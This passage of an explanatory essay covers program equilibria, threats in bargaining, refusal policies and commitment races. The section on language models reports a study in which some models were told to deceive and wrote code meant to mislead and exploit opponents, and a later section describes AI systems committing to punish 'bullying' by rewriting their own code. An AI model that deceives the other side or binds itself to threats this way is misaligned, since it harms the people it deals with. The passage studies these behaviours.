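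Many of these outcomes are unequal. In one of Oesterheld's examples in the interview, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the full cooperator averages 1.8 and the other player 3.4. The full cooperator would like to cooperate less, but if it switched to any other program, the other player would defect permanently and the full cooperator's payoff would be at most 1. The other player could cooperate as little as a third of the time, which would leave the full cooperator with an average of exactly 1.

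The same is true when Alice and Bob divide 100 units by each naming a demand, and get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Suppose they both submit a program that demands 60 for Alice and 40 for Bob if the two programs match, and 100 for its own side if they don't. Neither can gain by switching to a different program. But the same holds for a program that gives Alice 40 and Bob 60, or one that gives her 99 and him 1. Reading each other's programs lets them enforce any of these splits once they agree on it, but doesn't settle which one they should agree on. If Alice submits the program that favours her and Bob submits the one that favours him, both programs demand 100 and they get nothing. This is a risk whenever both sides try to commit first.

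Programs can also enforce threats. In the earlier example, Alice threatened to spoil Bob's 30-unit arrangement with Carol unless he accepted 15. Bob's security level is only 10, so the folk theorem also covers deals that give him less than 30. If Alice submits a program that makes this threat, Bob does best to accept, and she never has to spend the 5 units to carry it out. The folk theorem doesn't settle whether Bob should have submitted a program that gives in to threats.

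### When reading is not enough

Tennenholtz's proof relies on exact copies, so it is as fragile as his program for the prisoner's dilemma. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked which of the folk theorem's outcomes can be achieved by programs that simulate each other. They note that a program may be unable to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network, but can still run it without understanding it.

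With three players, simulations can multiply faster than they stop. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, it starts 2(1 − e) new simulations on average, which is more than one whenever e is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers. A program answers at once if the first number is below e. Otherwise it removes at least one number from the front and passes the rest to the programs it simulates. All the simulations then stop at the same point in the sequence. With this change, the programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than the minimum.

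Without shared random numbers, programs that only simulate each other cannot achieve the full folk theorem. Suppose Alice uses her own random numbers to cheat occasionally, and it takes both Bob and Carol to punish her. They run separate simulations of her, so Bob may see her cheat while Carol sees her cooperate. Bob then punishes her alone, which may not be enough to deter her.

Duclaux and colleagues examine a different limitation, in which each program has only partial information about the other. Suppose both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. If each player submits a single program rather than randomising over several, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing a program on sample inputs may not solve this problem, because the program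 may act differently on untested inputs.

### Leverage from one game to another

A program that can read its opponent can respond to how that opponent would play a different game. Suppose Alice and Bob can each put $100 into a machine that pays the other person $200. If both contribute, each gains $100. If only Alice contributes, she loses $100 and Bob gains $200. If neither contributes, neither gains or loses anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by keeping their money, whatever the other does.

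Alice and Bob each write a program before they know which of two games the programs will play. With probability p, the programs play the machine game, and neither can read the other's code. Otherwise, they divide $1,000. One program, chosen at random, makes an offer, and the other accepts or rejects it. In this game, each program can read the other's code, including the part that would have run in the machine game.

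Alice's program contributes to the machine. When dividing the $1,000, it claims $500 if Bob's program would have contributed too, and $500 plus a surcharge x if not. Once the machine game has been drawn, contributing gains nothing, much as paying on tails gains nothing in counterfactual mugging. But Alice and Bob write their programs before the draw, so even a causal decision theorist has reason to write one that contributes.

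Alice can set the surcharge, x, to fully compensate her for the $200 she loses in the machine game when Bob keeps his money. If p is the probability of the machine game, she expects 100p + 500(1 − p) when both programs contribute and −100p + (500 + x)(1 − p) when only hers does. These are equal when x = 200p/(1 − p). If the two games are equally likely, x is $200, so she asks for $700 and leaves Bob $300. Bob then expects $250 if his program keeps its money and $300 if it contributes.

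Alice already asks for $500 of the $1,000, so the surcharge can't exceed $500. Full compensation is therefore possible only if 200p/(1 − p) is at most 500, which means p can be at most 5/7, or about 71%.

Alice needs less than this to deter Bob. He gains only $100 in the machine game by keeping his money, so a surcharge of 100p/(1 − p) cancels his expected gain. With a maximum surcharge of $500, this works if p is at most 5/6, or about 83%.

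Only $500 of the $1,000 is available for compensation, since a surcharge of $1,000 would have Alice asking for $1,500 out of $1,000. Wrongly using the full $1,000 gives the condition 200p/(1 − p) ≤ 1,000, which also yields 5/6, but only because doubling both the loss and the money available leaves their ratio unchanged.

When p is between 5/7 and 5/6, Alice can make keeping the money unprofitable for Bob, but she can't recover her full expected loss if he keeps it anyway. At p = 0.8, for example, Bob expects to gain $80 by keeping the money, and the surcharge can cost him up to $100 on average. Alice expects to lose $160 and can recover at most $100 of it. At p = 0.9, Bob expects to gain $90 and pay a surcharge of at most $50 on average, so Alice can't make keeping the money unprofitable.

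All of this assumes that $500 each is the right starting point. If Bob's program treats $600 as his fair share, Alice can see the disagreement by reading the program, but that doesn't resolve it. The surcharge also works only if Bob's program agrees to pay it. If his program contributes nothing in the machine game and then refuses to take less than $500, the second game ends without a deal. If the games are equally likely, Bob then expects $100, still less than the $300 he would expect by contributing. But Alice expects to lose $50, which she could have avoided by never contributing.

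### Collateral

To protect herself against that loss, Alice needs collateral, something they both value that she can take without Bob's agreement if he doesn't do his part. Suppose they are certain to play the machine game. Collateral worth $100 to her would cover her loss if Bob kept his money, so she could contribute without risk. She would need collateral worth $200 to be as well off as if he had contributed.

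If she can take the collateral only when the programs play the other game, it must be worth at least 100p/(1 − p) to her to cover her expected loss. She still loses the $100 whenever the programs play the machine game and Bob keeps his money.

The collateral deters Bob to the extent that he values it, but it protects Alice only to the extent that she does. A family photograph worth $500 to him and nothing to her would give him a reason to contribute, but it wouldn't cover her loss if he didn't.

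Taking valuable collateral leaves Alice better off, so it isn't a threat by Schelling's test, and Bob has little reason to doubt that she would do it. He has more reason to worry that she will take it even if he contributes, so collateral usually comes with a safeguard, such as an escrow service or a legal system, that releases it to her only if he doesn't. If Bob can read the program that will decide whether to take the collateral, he can check for himself whether it would do so only if he fails to contribute.

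A continuing relationship can also provide collateral. If Alice usually gives Bob a fair share when she could take more, she can withhold part of that share after he lets her down. That part serves as collateral for what he owes her, provided she can take it without his consent.

### Language models as programmers

The results so far concern programs that researchers designed and analysed by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models could read and write such programs.

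The researchers first gave 12 models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. It still got 84% when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Asking a model to reason step by step helped a great deal, raising Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40% to 80%. The models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

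These scores are limited evidence about leverage because the test counts both tit for tat and a strategy that always cooperates as cooperative. Neither defects against an opponent that always cooperates, but a bargainer needs to tell them apart because only tit for tat retaliates. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write Python programs to play against each other. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the model saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a program that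 played ten rounds. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's previous program, and sometimes copied its main logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and were the only type that often wrote code that appeared designed to mislead. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent wrote a program that listed its possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply to each and chose the move with the best resulting score. The deceptive agents still did not do much better than their opponents. All three types generally earned the most when paired with cooperative agents, which the other two types moderately exploited.

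The researchers also calculated which types would spread if the more successful ones became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of only deceptive agents.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and moved towards versions of tit for tat, which responds to past moves and doesn't need the opponent's code. The models still adapted to each other's programs between stages, since GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later responses independent of the opponent's previous program. But much of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may have come from repeated play, which can support cooperation even when players can't read each other's code.

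In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) automated more of the code-writing. They gave a language model the opponent's code and had it write the best response it could, then improve that response using the payoffs and automatic tests for errors. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a cooperative task where agents gather food on a grid. The players in such tasks mostly want the same outcome, so the results show that models can adapt to code they read, but not whether a model can use its own code to get a larger share.

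## Can a threat built into a decision procedure be refused?

Suppose Alice submits a program that harms Bob unless he accepts less than half. Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining ruled out such threats by assumption. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) worked out how much they might gain a player, long before anyone studied program games. In Nash's 1953 model, each player first commits to a threat, which is what that player will do if the two fail to agree. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the players bargain from there.

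Let S be the most Alice and Bob can get in total, and let dA and dB be what they each get if talks fail. If they can transfer units freely, they split the gain from agreeing, S − dA − dB, equally. Alice gets dA plus half the gain, or (S + dA − dB)/2.

If S = 100 and neither of them gets anything without a deal, Alice gets 50. Now suppose she finds a way to hurt Bob that would lower her payoff by 5 and his by 35. If she commits to using it if talks fail, dA is −5 and dB is −35, so her share rises to (100 − 5 + 35)/2 = 65 and Bob's falls to 35. Since they reach a deal, Alice never has to hurt him.

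In general, a threat that would lower Alice's payoff by c and Bob's by h raises her share by (h − c)/2. The threat doesn't have to produce anything, as long as it would hurt Bob more than Alice. Alice would pay up to 15 units for the means to make this particular threat. If Bob then acquired the same threat against her, both disagreement payoffs would be −40, and each would again get 50, minus whatever they had spent on acquiring the threat.

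In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) study a version of this solution for any number of players. They present it as an estimate of what a player's position is worth, including the player's ability to inflict losses on others, after allowing for the losses that "spoilers" impose on themselves. Counting threats may well be right in such an estimate, since people do make concessions to avoid harm. That doesn't settle whether Bob should decide in a way that makes him worth threatening.

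### The case for never giving in

Suppose Alice either asks for an even split or commits to her threat and demands 65. Bob's procedure either gives in to the threat or refuses it. Alice's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Bob's procedure gives in | Bob's procedure refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for an even split | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Alice threatens | 65, 35 | −5, −35 |

If Alice can see that Bob would refuse, she would get −5 by threatening him and 50 from an even split, so she asks for the even split. Bob then gets 50 and doesn't suffer the harm. If she can see that he would give in, she threatens him and he gets 35. Bob therefore gets 15 more units if he is someone who would refuse.

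The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* makes the same point with blackmail. Omega, a near-perfect predictor, knows something embarrassing about a person and demands $100 to keep it quiet. Omega loses a little by making the threat, and would not have made it without predicting payment. Everyone agrees that the victim should commit beforehand to not paying, if they can. An updateless victim refuses to pay even without having made that commitment.

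*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's general claim that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade but "doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats." He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock, which has no such capacity. He makes an exception for opponents who want to punish particular ways of deciding and will accept a loss to do so.

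According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in to a threat encourages onlookers to make threats too, whereas an ordinary bargain gives nobody a reason to do harm. Reputation can also help the threatener, since carrying out a threat makes the next one more credible. The essay predicts, with considerable uncertainty, that the signal to onlookers will hurt the threatener more often than it helps.

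### When the threatener has already committed

The argument for refusing depends on Alice choosing after she has worked out what Bob will do. If her choice is already fixed, refusing never helps Bob. He gets 50 either way if she asks for an even split. If she threatens, refusing leaves him with −35 instead of 35.

DiGiovanni asks why an agent like Bob should be confident that Alice will respond to his policy. Bob doesn't base his own policy on hers, because that would let her exploit him. Alice may reason the same way and commit to a demand without looking at what he would do.

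Defenders of refusal can answer that it isn't rational to threaten someone who won't give in. That is true once Alice knows Bob's policy, but she may have had to commit when she could only guess at it. If she thought he would give in with probability q, she expected 65q − 5(1 − q) from threatening, which is more than 50 if q is above 11/14, or about 79%. So if she is 80% sure that Bob will give in, she expects to do better by threatening. If her estimates are accurate, Bob refuses one time in five, and then Alice gets −5 and Bob gets −35 even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

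How much this matters to Bob depends on how many threateners commit without first predicting his response. Suppose a share t of them do, while the rest predict him correctly and threaten only if he would give in. If he gives in, he gets 35 against every threatener. If he refuses, he gets 50 against those who predict his response and −35 against those who don't, for an average of 50 − 85t. Refusing is better only if t is below 3/17, or about 18%.

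The target of a threat may have no inherent advantage, even though threats destroy value and refusing them seems to protect it. A commenter on Mikhail Samin's *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (2024) argues that the two sides face much the same problem. Targets want a policy that ignores what the threatener has done, so that threateners will leave them alone, and threateners want one that ignores what the target will do, so that targets will give in. An understanding among targets that nobody gives in might favour them, but other things might favour the threateners. If each side hopes to bind itself first, they are in a race to commit.

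### Refusing some of the time

Samin's own proposal reduces the loss from refusing. It comes from *planecrash*, online fiction by Yudkowsky in which children learn a game where one player offers a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Bob accepts any offer he thinks is fair, and accepts unfair offers only with a probability low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

If Bob thinks 50 is fair and Alice wants to keep 70, he accepts with a probability just under 5/7, about 71%. She then expects just under 70 × 5/7 = 50, so she would do slightly better by offering an even split. In general, if she wants to keep k units, with k above 50, he accepts with a probability just under 50/k.

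| Alice keeps | Bob accepts just under | Bob's average | Average loss to failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | always | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 17 |
| 70 | 71% | 21 | 29 |
| 90 | 56% | 6 | 44 |

Alice's average is never more than 50. If Bob always rejected unfair offers, she would have the same reason to be fair, but he would get nothing from a proposer who made an unfair offer anyway. One reader of Samin's post had thought of a simpler rule, under which Bob's probability of accepting equals the share he is offered, so he accepts 40% of the money with probability 40%. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer. Samin points out that Bob would reject far more often than he needs to, since accepting with a probability just under 83% would be enough to deter a 40% offer.

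The rule works for threats too. Alice gains from threatening only if Bob gives in more than 11/14 of the time, so he can give in slightly less often. If she threatens him anyway, he averages about 20, while a firm refuser would get −35. If some threateners commit without reading Bob's decision procedure, he gets 50 from those who read it and 20 from those who don't. That beats always giving in as long as fewer than half of them commit blindly, whereas the limit for a firm refuser was 18%.

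But Bob needs to know what Alice stands to gain and lose from the threat to find the right probability. If she lost nothing by carrying it out, he would have to refuse slightly more often, because she would risk less by trying. Samin advises people who know nothing about the threatener's payoffs never to give in, but this brings back the drawbacks of firm refusal exactly when Bob is least informed.

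### Honest disagreements

Alice may want 60 because she sincerely believes that 60 is fair. Perhaps she thinks she did more of the work. Bob can't treat sincere demands differently, or Alice would gain by persuading herself that 60 is fair, so he still turns her down about one time in six. On average, this destroys 17 of the 100 units. Bob loses about 7 of them, averaging 33 instead of the 40 he would get by always accepting, and Alice loses about 10, averaging 50 instead of 60.

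Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, had earlier suggested a way to handle disagreements about fairness without using chance. An agent may accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair. If Bob thinks Alice deserves 50 of 100 units and she thinks he deserves 40, they could settle on 49 for her and 39 for him and give up the remaining 12. Each gets less than the other considers fair, so neither gains from the other's concession. Under this rule an agent never gives in to blackmail, because the blackmailer would end up with more than the agent considers fair.

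Stuart Armstrong proposed in the comments that each should get what the other considers fair. Alice would get 50 and Bob 40, which is better for both. But then Alice's claim doesn't affect her own payoff, so she could announce that Bob deserves only 10 and still get 50. Another commenter worried about "pirates", who would do this whenever it didn't lower their own payoff. Yudkowsky's version avoids the problem by taking a little more from both sides for each step away from what either considers fair, so an inflated claim reduces the payoff of the person who makes it.

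Both versions assume that the parties can agree to waste part of what they have. When Alice makes a single offer that Bob can only accept or reject, the only way he can waste anything is to reject it sometimes.

The rejection rule also gets harder to apply when Alice can make a second offer. Suppose she asks for 90, and if Bob refuses, she offers an even split, which he accepts. She gets 90 about 5/9 of the time and 50 otherwise, for an average of about 72. Samin suggests that Bob turn down every early offer and use the lottery only for her last one. A commenter replies that people sometimes have good reasons to come back with a better offer, such as learning that their alternative is worse than they expected. Bob can't always tell such a person from someone who is testing him, and he loses some good deals if he refuses to reopen talks with either.

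It is also unclear whether Bob should revise his idea of fairness if others keep rejecting it. The children in *planecrash* revise theirs, and they reject fewer offers as they come to agree. Samin thinks this suits children learning to play with other children, but that an adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise anything, and certainly not towards an uneven split. The commenter who raised the question accepts that the rule wastes little in a simple division. But in a complicated negotiation, where views of fairness can differ in many ways, it could waste almost as much as never giving in.

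### Dividing the gains without counting threats

The rejection rule depends on a fair split but includes no method for determining one. If Alice and Bob used Nash's 1953 solution as their standard, Bob would consider 65 a fair share for Alice given her threat, and the rule would not protect him from it.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show why that standard is hard to replace. They found that when two players can pay each other, Nash's solution coincides with the other main solutions that take threats into account, and they gave a simple formula for it. They call this shared solution the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Each player gets half of the largest total the two could earn together, plus or minus an adjustment. The adjustment comes from an imagined contest in which each player tries to maximise half the difference between their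 own payoff and the other's.

In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where 40 hot dogs can be sold a day, and a beach, where 100 can. If both go to the same place, they split the sales equally. The first seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2. Together they earn the most, $240, when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach, and an equal split would give each $120. In the imaginary contest both go to the beach, where the first earns $50 and the second $100. Half the difference is $25, which is subtracted from the first seller's $120 and added to the second's, so the first should end up with $95 and the second with $145. Since the first earns only $40 at the airport, the second pays the first $55.

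Kalai and Kalai proved that the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies six conditions, including efficiency and the requirement that a player never does worse by gaining an extra action. Together these conditions force the solution to reward threats, although they look harmless.

Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects that the CoCo value encourages people to invent nastier ways to hurt each other just to improve their bargaining positions. Someone who gains a free way to do something the other person would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500. Diffractor would give up the condition that extra actions never leave a player worse off, because it fails in Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, since any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver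 gets a steering wheel, the opponent will start asking them to swerve some of the time.

Without that condition, an extra option can make an agent worse off, so the agent can gain by getting rid of it, for instance by pulling out the steering wheel. Diffractor would pay someone who was stuck with a harmful action through no choice of their own, but not someone who had alternatives. To apply this rule, Bob would have to know why Alice has no steering wheel.

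A commenter on Samin's post raises the same difficulty by asking what an agent that refuses threats should do about a boulder rolling towards its car. The agent should obviously swerve, but that gives Alice a reason to make herself look like a boulder, or to send someone with no authority to discuss terms, as companies do with customer service staff. Samin answers that the agent swerves for natural boulders but not for those somebody created in the hope that it would swerve. This policy is sensible if the agent can tell the two apart. The same commenter asks whether anyone can derive these answers from a formal decision theory, and another commenter recalls Yudkowsky calling that an open problem.

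### Milder fallback points

Diffractor's replacement for the CoCo value keeps the equal split of the gains but changes the disagreement point. Under the CoCo value, each player chooses a fallback to do well in the bargaining, and might regret the choice if talks failed. Diffractor would allow only fallbacks that each player would want to follow, given what the other is doing. Alice loses 5 units by hurting Bob, so she would not want to do it if talks failed. The disagreement point therefore stays at (0, 0), and each gets 50. Nothing changes for the hot-dog sellers, because going to the beach is best for each whatever the other does.

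More exactly, the fallback is a correlated equilibrium, a plan from which no player can gain by deviating alone and which may use a shared random signal. A traffic light is such a signal, since a driver who sees red is better off stopping if the other driver has green. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

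Diffractor doesn't regard this as a solution and names two problems. First, many games have more than one correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, Alice could drive straight while Bob swerves, or the reverse, or they could toss a coin to decide who swerves. Each equilibrium gives a different disagreement point, and the players will disagree about which to use. Second, with three or more players, it is unclear what a group could earn without the others, because that depends on whether the others cooperate or fight among themselves.

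Diffractor discounts Alice's threat because she wouldn't want to carry it out once talks had failed. A commenter makes the more basic objection that an updateless agent would still carry it out if that policy had looked best beforehand. By this argument, using the milder fallback means assuming that Alice isn't the sort of agent that can build a threat into its decision procedure.

The commenter adds that agents might change their preferences before the bargaining starts. If Alice came to enjoy hurting Bob, so that it was worth 1 to her instead of −5, it would become a fallback she wanted to follow. The formula would then give her (100 + 1 + 35)/2 = 68, even more than her original threat did. The commenter doesn't put much weight on this, since the scheme gives agents no reason to report their preferences honestly anyway. Another suggestion in the comments is to base the disagreement point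 on what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. That would tie it to evidence, but there will be little evidence if the parties nearly always agree.

In September 2022 Diffractor introduced the ROSE value, another attempt at a bargaining solution that resists threats. Samin lists it among the standards of fairness that people might use with the rejection rule. Alice's threat provides a test for any proposed solution. If acquiring the threat still raises her share above 50, the solution doesn't resist threats.

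Passing that test would give Bob a better standard for deciding what to refuse, but Alice might not share it. DiGiovanni grants, for the sake of argument, that all agents who want a symmetric solution would settle on the same one. Even then, Bob is safe only if nearly every agent powerful enough to matter wants a symmetric solution, or if those who don't will adjust to his policy, and DiGiovanni finds neither plausible.

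### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

So far we have assumed that Bob can recognize a threat. Schelling's test, that a threat is something Alice would rather not carry out when the time comes, settles some cases. A commenter on Samin's post warns that people who ignore every "threat" will soon ignore a bank that says it will repossess their house if they don't pay the mortgage. The bank would rather have the house than an unpaid loan, so it isn't making a threat in Schelling's sense, and Samin agrees.

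Punishment for crime is harder to classify. Jailing one offender may cost the state more than it gains, but as another commenter points out, the state has an interest in following through because others are watching. By the same reasoning, an extortionist with a reputation to protect may gain by hurting a victim who won't pay. If future benefits count, both the state and the extortionist pass Schelling's test.

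It also doesn't settle what either party was entitled to in the first place. Suppose Bob has taken water from Alice's land for years without paying, and the water is worth 30 to him. They are now considering a joint project that would bring them 100 in total and replace his use of the water. Alice says that if they can't agree, she will shut the water off, which would neither cost nor save her anything.

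If the disagreement point includes the water, Bob starts with 30 and Alice's fair share is (100 − 30)/2 = 35. If it doesn't, they both start with nothing and her share is 50. Alice asks for 50, which she believes is an even split. Bob believes 15 of that is extortion, so under the rejection rule he accepts with probability just under 35/50. Each sincerely thinks the other is being unreasonable, and they fail to agree about three times in ten.

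Knowing more about Alice's payoffs wouldn't help much. By Schelling's test, shutting off the water would be a threat if it left her 1 unit worse off, but not if it left her 1 unit better off. Bob loses 30 either way. They disagree about whether he had a right to the water. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier would start the bargaining from a position that leaves out whatever the parties could gain by coercing each other, but Alice and Bob would still have to agree on whether shutting off the water is coercion.

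A similar question arises in contract law when one party threatens to break a contract unless the other accepts new terms. Elhauge argues in the *University of Chicago Law Review* that the legal standards suggest a "contrived-threat test". A court that applies such a test can impose its ruling on both sides.

Without a court to decide what counts as bullying, agents may each enforce their own definition. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems both resolve to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Where the two solutions differ, one system can make a demand it considers reasonable that the other has already committed to punishing as bullying.

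## What happens when both sides try to commit first?

The two AI systems that punished bullying had each decided what counted as bullying before they met. If they had waited to learn about each other, they might have agreed on a definition. Daniel Kokotajlo gave this example in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), where he also explains why they might not wait.

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it is worried enough about its reputation. If Bob is such an agent and learns that Alice has already committed to a demand, he treats the demand as fixed and chooses his best response. An agent that adjusts to whatever it learns can therefore be exploited by one that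 committed earlier. Each side wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, which leads to a commitment race.

Which side committed "earlier" depends on how much each knew about the other when they committed, not on the clock. If Alice commits on Monday and Bob commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, he hasn't adjusted to her, so the delay doesn't hurt him. But if he works out just by thinking that someone like Alice would probably demand 70 units, he has learned something about her commitment and may start adjusting to it. That gives him a reason to commit before he has thought for long, when he is more likely to choose badly.

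Kokotajlo acknowledges that agents also have a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic. The essay compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes the pot grow, or taking the larger share and ending the game. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would like to stop just before the other does.

Serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not stay rare with AI. He says software can bind itself more easily than a person can, by changing its own code, and can more easily convince others that it has done so. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against or have less reason to care about their reputations. Kokotajlo considers this a risk worth studying but doesn't predict that disastrous commitments will be the norm.

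### A demand game

Suppose Alice and Bob divide 100 units by each demanding 30, 50 or 70. If the demands total 100 or less, each gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Alice's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Bob demands 30 | Bob demands 50 | Bob demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Alice demands 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Alice demands 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

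If Alice knew Bob's demand, she would ask for whatever was left. Suppose instead she thinks he will demand 30 with probability q, 50 with probability r, and 70 otherwise. Demanding 30 always gets her 30. Demanding 50 works unless he demands 70, so it gets her 50(q + r) on average. Demanding 70 works only if he demands 30, so it gets her 70q on average.

Demanding 70 is better than demanding 50 if 70q > 50(q + r), or q > 2.5r. It is better than demanding 30 if q > 3/7, or about 43%. So Alice should demand 70 only if she thinks Bob is fairly likely to ask for little, and much more likely to ask for little than for half.

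Suppose Alice has seen Bob compromise before, and thinks there is a 60% chance that he will demand 30, a 20% chance that he will demand 50 and a 20% chance that he will demand 70. She expects 42 from demanding 70, 40 from demanding 50 and 30 from demanding 30, so she demands 70. Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice will demand 50, because he has noticed that people usually ask for an even split, and a 10% chance of each of the other demands. He expects 45 from demanding 50, 30 from demanding 30 and only 7 from demanding 70, so he demands 50. Their demands add up to 120, so they both get nothing.

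Neither belief was unreasonable, since Alice gave a one-in-five chance to the demand Bob made and Bob gave a one-in-ten chance to hers. If Alice had shifted just five percentage points of probability from Bob demanding 30 to Bob demanding 50, she would have asked for half and they would have had a deal.

DiGiovanni distinguishes strategies that are best given what an agent knows when it chooses from those that turn out best. A fight always leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, but neither side necessarily reasoned badly. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more kinds of agent will accept fair demands. But some agents may have values or beliefs extreme enough that they think an aggressive demand is worth the risk.

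### The penalty for looking first

Bob could avoid the clash by finding out what Alice has demanded. Suppose she registers her program on a server that he can read before he chooses his own, and he thinks it demands 30 with probability 20%, 50 with probability 50% and 70 with probability 30%. If he looks and then asks for whatever is left, he expects to get 14 + 25 + 9 = 48. Without looking, his best demand is 50, which gets him 35 on average and leaves him with nothing 30% of the time.

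But Alice can add a line to her program that demands 70 whenever Bob has read the server. If he looks at her demand, he probably intends to adjust to it. She would then get 50 by asking for 50, whereas asking for 70 gets her 70 if he gives in and nothing if he doesn't. She therefore prefers to ask for 70 if she thinks he will give in more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71%.

The penalty can stop Bob from looking, but it doesn't always. If he is sure her program contains this line, he expects only 30 from looking, while demanding 50 blindly gets him 35 on average. If he thinks it contains the line with probability d, he expects 48 − 18d from looking, which is more than 35 when d is below 13/18, or about 72%. Even if he is sure the line is there, he might look because he prefers 30 for certain to a 70% chance of 50.

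Alice has to be able to tell that he looked. If the server keeps no record of its readers, her extra line does nothing. If it keeps a record that her program can't use, she could watch the server herself until he has looked, and then lock in a program that always demands 70.

Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, tested a similar game on people at the University of Copenhagen. Two players divided 100 points, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. The second player chose whether to see the first player's demand before making their own. The first player learned of this choice and then made a demand. Each participant played 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners.

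In theory, a second player who looks at the first player's demand should get almost nothing, because the first player can demand nearly everything. A second player who visibly refuses to look should get half. The actual results were less extreme but went in the same direction.

| | Second player looked | Second player didn't look |
|---|---|---|
| First player's average demand | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| First player's average earnings | 45.9 | 46.1 |
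| Second player's average earnings | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| Pairs that reached a deal | 76% | 93% |

The share of second players who looked fell from more than 60% at the start to less than 15% by the end. *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010), the published report of the experiment, likewise concludes that people learn to avoid the information, but only after substantial time. Poulsen thinks people arrive with a habit of treating information as useful, which it is in most everyday decisions.

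In another version of the game, second players saw the demand whether they wanted to or not. First players asked for 60.2 on average, slightly less than the 63.3 they asked of people who had chosen to look. Poulsen suggests that they took the choice to look as a sign that the other player would accept a large demand. Alice adds the extra line to her program for the same reason. Asking for more didn't earn first players more, however, because some second players who saw a large demand made an incompatible one out of spite.

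Refusing to look helped only when the first player knew about it. When first players couldn't tell whether the second player had looked, they asked for 59.9 on average. Under those conditions, second players who looked earned 33.7, while those who didn't look earned 21.4.

The experiment gives less reason to worry about blind commitments. When the second player hadn't looked, nearly nine in ten people on each side demanded exactly 50. If r is that high, q can't be large enough to make 70 worth demanding. But half is an obvious answer when two strangers divide 100 points. It was much less obvious to Alice and Bob when they disagreed about who had a right to the water, so refusing to look could leave them both committed to incompatible demands.

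### When it helps not to know

Information unrelated to the other side's demand can also hurt an agent. Suppose a coin toss determines whether Bob would gain 3 units or lose 5 by cheating Alice in a joint project. If he doesn't know how the coin landed, he would lose 1 unit on average by cheating, so he plays fair and Alice can trust him. If she knows that he has seen the coin, she should expect him to cheat half the time. She may then refuse to work with him, even though he would have been willing not to look.

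*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who doesn't, or hurts both. These surprises can be ruled out only in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and then only under certain conditions.

Kandel, Mugerman and Winter studied whether people recognise this in *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025). They showed pairs of participants two games and asked each person whether they wanted to find out, for free, which one they would play. Before the game began, each player learned whether the other had chosen to find out. In one setting the players had common interests in both games, in another they had conflicting interests in both, and in a third there was one game of each kind. The researchers compared the same people's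 choices across settings and also compared the choices of different groups.

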